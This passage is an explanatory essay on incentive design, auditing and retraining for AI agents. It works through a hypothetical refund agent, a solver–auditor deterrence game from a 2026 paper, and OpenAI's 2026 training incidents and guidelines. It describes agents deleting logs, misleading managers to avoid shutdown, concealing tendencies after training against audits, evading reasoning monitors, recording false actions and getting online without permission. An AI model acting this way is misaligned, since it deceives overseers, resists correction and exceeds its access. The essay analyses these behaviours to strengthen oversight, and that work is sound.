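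Threatening most current systems with a penalty would have little effect. DeBardeleben notes that they have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that any continuity between one task and the next usually comes from the software around the model. A threat that did influence a system could be worse than one that had no effect, because a system that acts to avoid a penalty can do so either by behaving well or by evading detection.

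Suppose the refund agent loses 10 points whenever an investigator finds one of its mistakes. If it leaves its log alone, she finds 80% of them, so it loses an average of 8 points per mistake. If it can delete the log entry and reduce her chance of finding the mistake to 30%, it loses an average of only 3. The company could add a penalty for tampering, but the total penalty would have to exceed about 27 points (8 / 0.3) to make deletion the worse option for the agent. If the agent became good enough at hiding mistakes to reduce her chance to 5%, the total would have to exceed 160.

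Penalties that involve shutdown conflict with corrigibility. In the earlier shutdown-button example, the agent could mislead its managers to cut its chance of being halted from 50% to 10%, though its work would suffer slightly. If shutdown scores 0, misleading them raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 8.1. If the designers make shutdown a punishment that scores −10, misleading them raises the expected score from 0 to 7.1, so the punishment more than doubles what the agent gains by deceiving them.

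The best argument for incentives starts from the fact that nobody can watch everything. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) compares the usual method of correcting a model's outputs one at a time to a city that has no property rights or traffic laws and keeps order only by sending a police officer to every dispute. As agents take more steps without supervision, this method catches a smaller share of what they do. A city with good institutions needs fewer officers because most people do better by trading than by stealing.

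Chai proposes building AI systems from modules that compete for computing resources, with the competition arranged so that each module uses the fewest resources by behaving well. A module responsible for rules would make unrestrained exploration take more of the exploring module's resources. People would still choose the modules, set the rules of competition and monitor the results. Chai claims that the design could make misbehaviour use more resources and be easier to detect and correct, but not that it would eliminate misbehaviour.

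This avoids giving the whole system a fear of shutdown, but the argument is conceptual, and it faces a problem Chai raises about current training. A system may learn to satisfy a measure without serving the measure's purpose. Modules that earn resources through measured performance could do the same.

A more modest scheme might work for the refund agent. The company could deduct 1 point for a mistake that the agent reports and 10 for one that an investigator finds. If she finds 30% of unreported mistakes, the agent loses 3 points on average by staying silent, so it does better to report. The scheme fails if the agent can reduce her chance of finding a mistake to below 10%, so the company still has to keep the log out of the agent's reach. It should also make sure that stopping the agent never affects its score, so that the score gives the agent no reason to avoid being switched off.

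### A deterrence game between two models

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to commit a crime by comparing what they would gain with the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. Under this theory, a government can deter crime by catching more offenders or punishing them more severely.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's theory to training. One model, the solver, produces answers, and another, the auditor, decides which to check. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive only in the sense that training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, so neither model has to fear anything.

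The solver receives r_A for an answer that passes an audit or isn't audited, and r_M if an audit catches it misbehaving. It also gains Ω from misbehaving, because ordinary training can reward answers that merely sound right. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a bad answer, and loses r_fp for challenging a good one and r_audit for every audit.

Let a be the chance of an audit and g the chance that the solver behaves well. Misbehaviour gains the solver Ω and costs it a × (r_A − r_M) on average, so it has no preference between behaving well and badly when

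a = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The auditor has no preference between auditing and not auditing when

g = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

These two values are an equilibrium because neither model can do better by changing what it does. The equilibrium is mixed because both models vary their behaviour at random.

If r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2 and r_fp = 0.6, the auditor checks 0.5 / 2 = 25% of answers, and the solver behaves well 0.8 / 1.6 = 50% of the time. If the designers raise the penalty for getting caught so that r_M = −4, the audit rate falls to 0.5 / 5 = 10%, but the solver still behaves well only 50% of the time.

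A heavier penalty doesn't change how often the solver behaves well, because the auditor adjusts. If the solver responded by behaving well more often, the auditor would lose more by challenging good answers than it gained by catching bad ones, so it would audit less. The solver could then misbehave more safely. The audit rate falls until it cancels out the heavier penalty. At equilibrium, only the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver behaves well.

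| Rewards | Answers audited | Good answers | Bad answers that nobody audits, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Heavier penalty for the solver (r_M = −4) | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| Cheaper audits (r_audit = 0.1) | 25% | 56% | 33% |
| Larger reward for a catch (r_catch = 3) | 25% | 78% | 17% |

The heavier penalty makes matters worse because the solver misbehaves as often as before and the auditor misses more of it. The designers would do better to make audits cheaper or reward the auditor more for catching misbehaviour.

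All of this depends on the auditor being free to audit less. If the company fixed the audit rate at 30%, the solver would lose 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average by misbehaving and gain only 0.5, so it would do best by always behaving well. With the heavier penalty, any fixed rate above 10% would be enough. Severe penalties can therefore replace some audits, as Becker's theory suggests, but only if someone commits to the remaining audits and keeps doing them after the system starts to look safe.

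Agarwal and colleagues outline a procedure that partly does this. An independent judge, such as a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. An auditor that stopped flagging answers could no longer conceal the solver's errors and would lose points for those it missed. The refund company already reviews a random 2% of decisions. If its reviewers never made mistakes, the gap between r_A and r_M would have to exceed 25 for that sample alone to deter a gain of 0.5 (0.5 / 0.02). If they recognised only three-quarters of bad decisions and never rejected good ones, the gap would have to exceed about 33.

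### Why the rewards have to change

Ideally, the solver would always behave well and the auditor would do no unnecessary work. With fixed rewards, this can't last, because once the solver always behaves well, the auditor learns to stop auditing, and the solver then learns that it can misbehave. The mixed equilibrium, in which the solver sometimes misbehaves and the auditor sometimes audits, isn't generally stable either, so the two models may not settle there.

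But models learn gradually, which gives the designers time to react. Agarwal and colleagues use a controller that changes the set of rewards during training. It keeps one set fixed while both models adapt, measures the results on new problems, and then chooses the next set from a list of eight. It favours sets that have recently worked well but keeps trying the others. If it switched before the models had adapted, the results would be a poor measure of how well each set worked.

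The controller scores the results on a separate scale that represents what people want. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

### What the experiment found

Agarwal and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, as both solver and auditor. The solver either writes a Python program or declines. The auditor then either writes a single test meant to make the program fail or declines to challenge it. Software runs the program against the correct tests to determine whether the solver or the auditor was right. Agarwal and colleagues count each incorrect program submitted as a hallucination, and measure hallucinations as a share of all attempts, including those where the solver declines.

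| Training method | Hallucinations at the end |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, using the first set on the controller's list | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 for being wrong or right | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The rate started at 61.9%, so only the changing rewards made much difference. They produced a rate 52% below that of the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, the rate was 56.75% with the changing rewards, compared with 84% for the model trained on rewards of 0 or 1.

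The second row of the table illustrates the theory most clearly. As the solver improved, the auditor lost its incentive to keep checking. Partway through training, it declined to challenge 99.7% of the time and missed most of the remaining errors.

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, which can be useful because the solver mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer those, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the model trained on rewards of 0 or 1, and scored lower than the untrained model on the scale of what people want. A hallucination rate can also be misleading on its own. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining reduced its rate to 1% by declining 97.5% of the time.

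Agarwal and colleagues also trained each version only once, so luck could explain some of the difference. The result may not hold outside programming, because answers in other fields can rarely be checked as reliably. No test can show, for example, whether a customer deserved a refund. It also isn't clear that the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were almost identical. None of the alternatives tested changed the rewards at random, so random changes might have worked just as well.

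For now, the experiment supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that an auditor's incentives can fade as the system it checks improves. The same could happen to human auditors at the refund company if it paid them for each error they found. As the agent improved, they would earn less and might move to other work, just when the remaining errors were hardest to find. A fixed fee for each decision they check, plus a bonus for catching planted errors, would give them a reason to continue.

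### From an audit finding to the next version

People change an AI model's behaviour mainly by retraining it. Suppose an auditor finds that the refund agent ignores photographs. To prevent the same error in the next version, the company collects claims in which the photographs matter and records the correct decision for each. It trains the agent on some of these claims, tests it on the rest, and checks that the agent hasn't become worse at anything else.

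The company also has to check where its training data comes from. If the agent mishandled 300 claims before anyone noticed, a successor trained on past decisions will learn those mistakes too. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI recommends developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring other models. Developers could then remove the model's influence.

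Ordinary monitoring may take a long time to show whether the retraining worked. Suppose a month's sample of 6,000 decisions contained four refusals that ignored photographs, and the next month's contains one. Even if the retraining had done nothing, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing one or none. A targeted test is much more informative. If the old version ignored the photographs in 60 of 300 claims the company had set aside, and the new one ignores them in 6, the improvement is obvious.

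### When training spoils the audit

The same process can make an audit useless. If developers train a model until it passes, they reward anything that leads to a pass, including behaviour that the audit can't detect.

Suppose an audit finds that a model has a harmful tendency, and the developer trains the model against the audit until it passes. Assume this training removes the tendency 60% of the time and only teaches the model to conceal it the other 40%. The model passes in both cases, so the pass provides no information, and there is still a 40% chance that the tendency remains. A second audit not used in the training is much more useful. Suppose it detects the tendency, when present, 58% of the time, which was the success rate of the best tool in the *AuditBench* tests. If it finds nothing, the chance that the tendency remains falls to about 22% (0.4 × 0.42 / (0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6)).

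A developer can also get a meaningless pass without training on the audit. If each audit has an independent 42% chance of missing the tendency, a developer that makes trivial changes to the model and repeats the audit has a 93% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A report should therefore include how many versions the developer submitted and whether any were trained on the audit's questions.

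The refund company should divide its findings in the same way. It can train the agent on some of the claims it got wrong, but an auditor should keep the rest hidden from the people who train it. Once the company has used a claim for training, the agent's success on that claim is weak evidence of how it handles others.

### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be excellent evidence. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face relied on it to work out what the agents were trying to do. Developers could easily ruin this evidence by training on it.

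Suppose the refund agent writes, "This customer is unlikely to complain, so I'll refuse," and then refuses a valid claim. During reinforcement learning, a grader (usually another program) scores what the agent does. If the grader reads the reasoning and deducts points for that sentence, the agent can improve its score by paying the claim or by just leaving out the sentence, which is a much smaller change. Leaving out the sentence doesn't improve the score if the grader sees only the decision.

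In September 2026 OpenAI recommended the second arrangement in guidelines for training models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors that read it. OpenAI also advises developers to penalise models that try to hack their test environments. Together, these recommendations mean that developers should train on a model's actions and keep its reasoning as evidence.

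A grader that sees only the agent's decisions can't tell a refusal made for a bad reason from the same refusal made for a good one. The company can partly make up for this by using what its monitors find to write better tests. For example, it could give the agent pairs of claims that are identical except that one comes from a customer who often complains and the other from a customer who never has. If the agent treats them differently, the grader can penalise the decision without reading the reasoning.

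Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough. If the company discards versions until one produces reasoning that looks clean, it is manually selecting for clean-looking reasoning. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set blocking thresholds.

### What OpenAI changed after the incidents

OpenAI stopped and restarted its most advanced training twice in the three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

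| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and is tightening its test environments, network access and permissions |
| 28 August | It restarts the run |
| 3 September | It begins to release GPT-6 Astra, with the model's full cybersecurity abilities limited to a small group of testers |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets online without permission, and OpenAI then pauses training of its most capable models |
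| 28 September | It publishes guidelines for safer training, and the press reports that it has shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes training, without internet access |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the August changes, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date of the restart. The limit on Astra's abilities comes from Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Restricting access in this way wasn't new. DeBardeleben notes that in June, Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 but still offered the model only through a trusted-access programme, because its cybersecurity abilities could do serious damage.

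OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company had planned to release it to the public in October. This is a clear case of a test result changing a developer's plans before a model could harm any customers.

The September guidelines would make such decisions more systematic. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed and evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as a goal and admits that AI models are harder to analyse.

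IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident. This is close to DeBardeleben's recommendation that more than one person approve the plan and that penalties fall on people with careers to lose. But all the approvers work for the company that wants the run to go ahead, so the arrangement doesn't replace an outside auditor.

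Some of the recommendations fit particular failures from earlier in the year better than others do. One would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. That would have helped on 19 July, when hours passed before anyone tried to stop the agents, but not on 27 June, when staff saw the alert, discussed it and let the run continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts does address the June failure.

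The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. This would have removed the doubt about whether agents had edited some of the evidence from July. But some of those agents had recorded one action while carrying out another, and tamper-proof storage would preserve the false version. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and don't apply to models already in use inside or outside the company.

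By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company keeps models contained during research, tests and monitors them while its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Whether the changes worked

Despite the August changes, an agent got online 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. OpenAI noticed and contained the problem, which is better than what happened in July, so its monitoring may have improved even though its barriers failed.

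Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but OpenAI chose the tests and reported the results itself, and the fixes don't show how many flaws the agents missed.

One of these flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, so the fix protected almost nobody for months. An audit finding can fail in the same way if the refund company corrects its agent's instructions in a test copy but never updates the copy that customers use.

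The best outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, which reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. Their review is therefore good evidence that the safeguards had been weak, but it doesn't show that they are now strong.

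A period without incidents wouldn't prove that the agents' behaviour had changed either. OpenAI's agents reached outside systems without permission on 26 May, 18 June, 11 July and 20 September, an average gap of 39 days. If incidents had continued at random at that rate after training resumed, there would still be about a 29% chance of seeing none in the 48 days up to 18 November. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 117 days.

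These four dates don't include every incident, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If incidents were more frequent than once every 39 days, a period with no reported incidents would be stronger evidence of improvement. But it is evidence only if someone would have noticed an incident during that period, and OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice its agent's access to the Medicare portal.

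Repeating the same attacks on the old and new safeguards would be far more informative. If METR and Redwood could hide an agent's actions in 20 of 20 attempts before the patches and in none of 20 afterwards, that would be good evidence that the patches worked against those attacks. New attacks that OpenAI hadn't seen would show whether the patches also worked against others. When its model's developer says it has fixed a fault, the refund company can ask for the same kind of evidence. It can also test the new version on its own held-back claims before letting it make payments.
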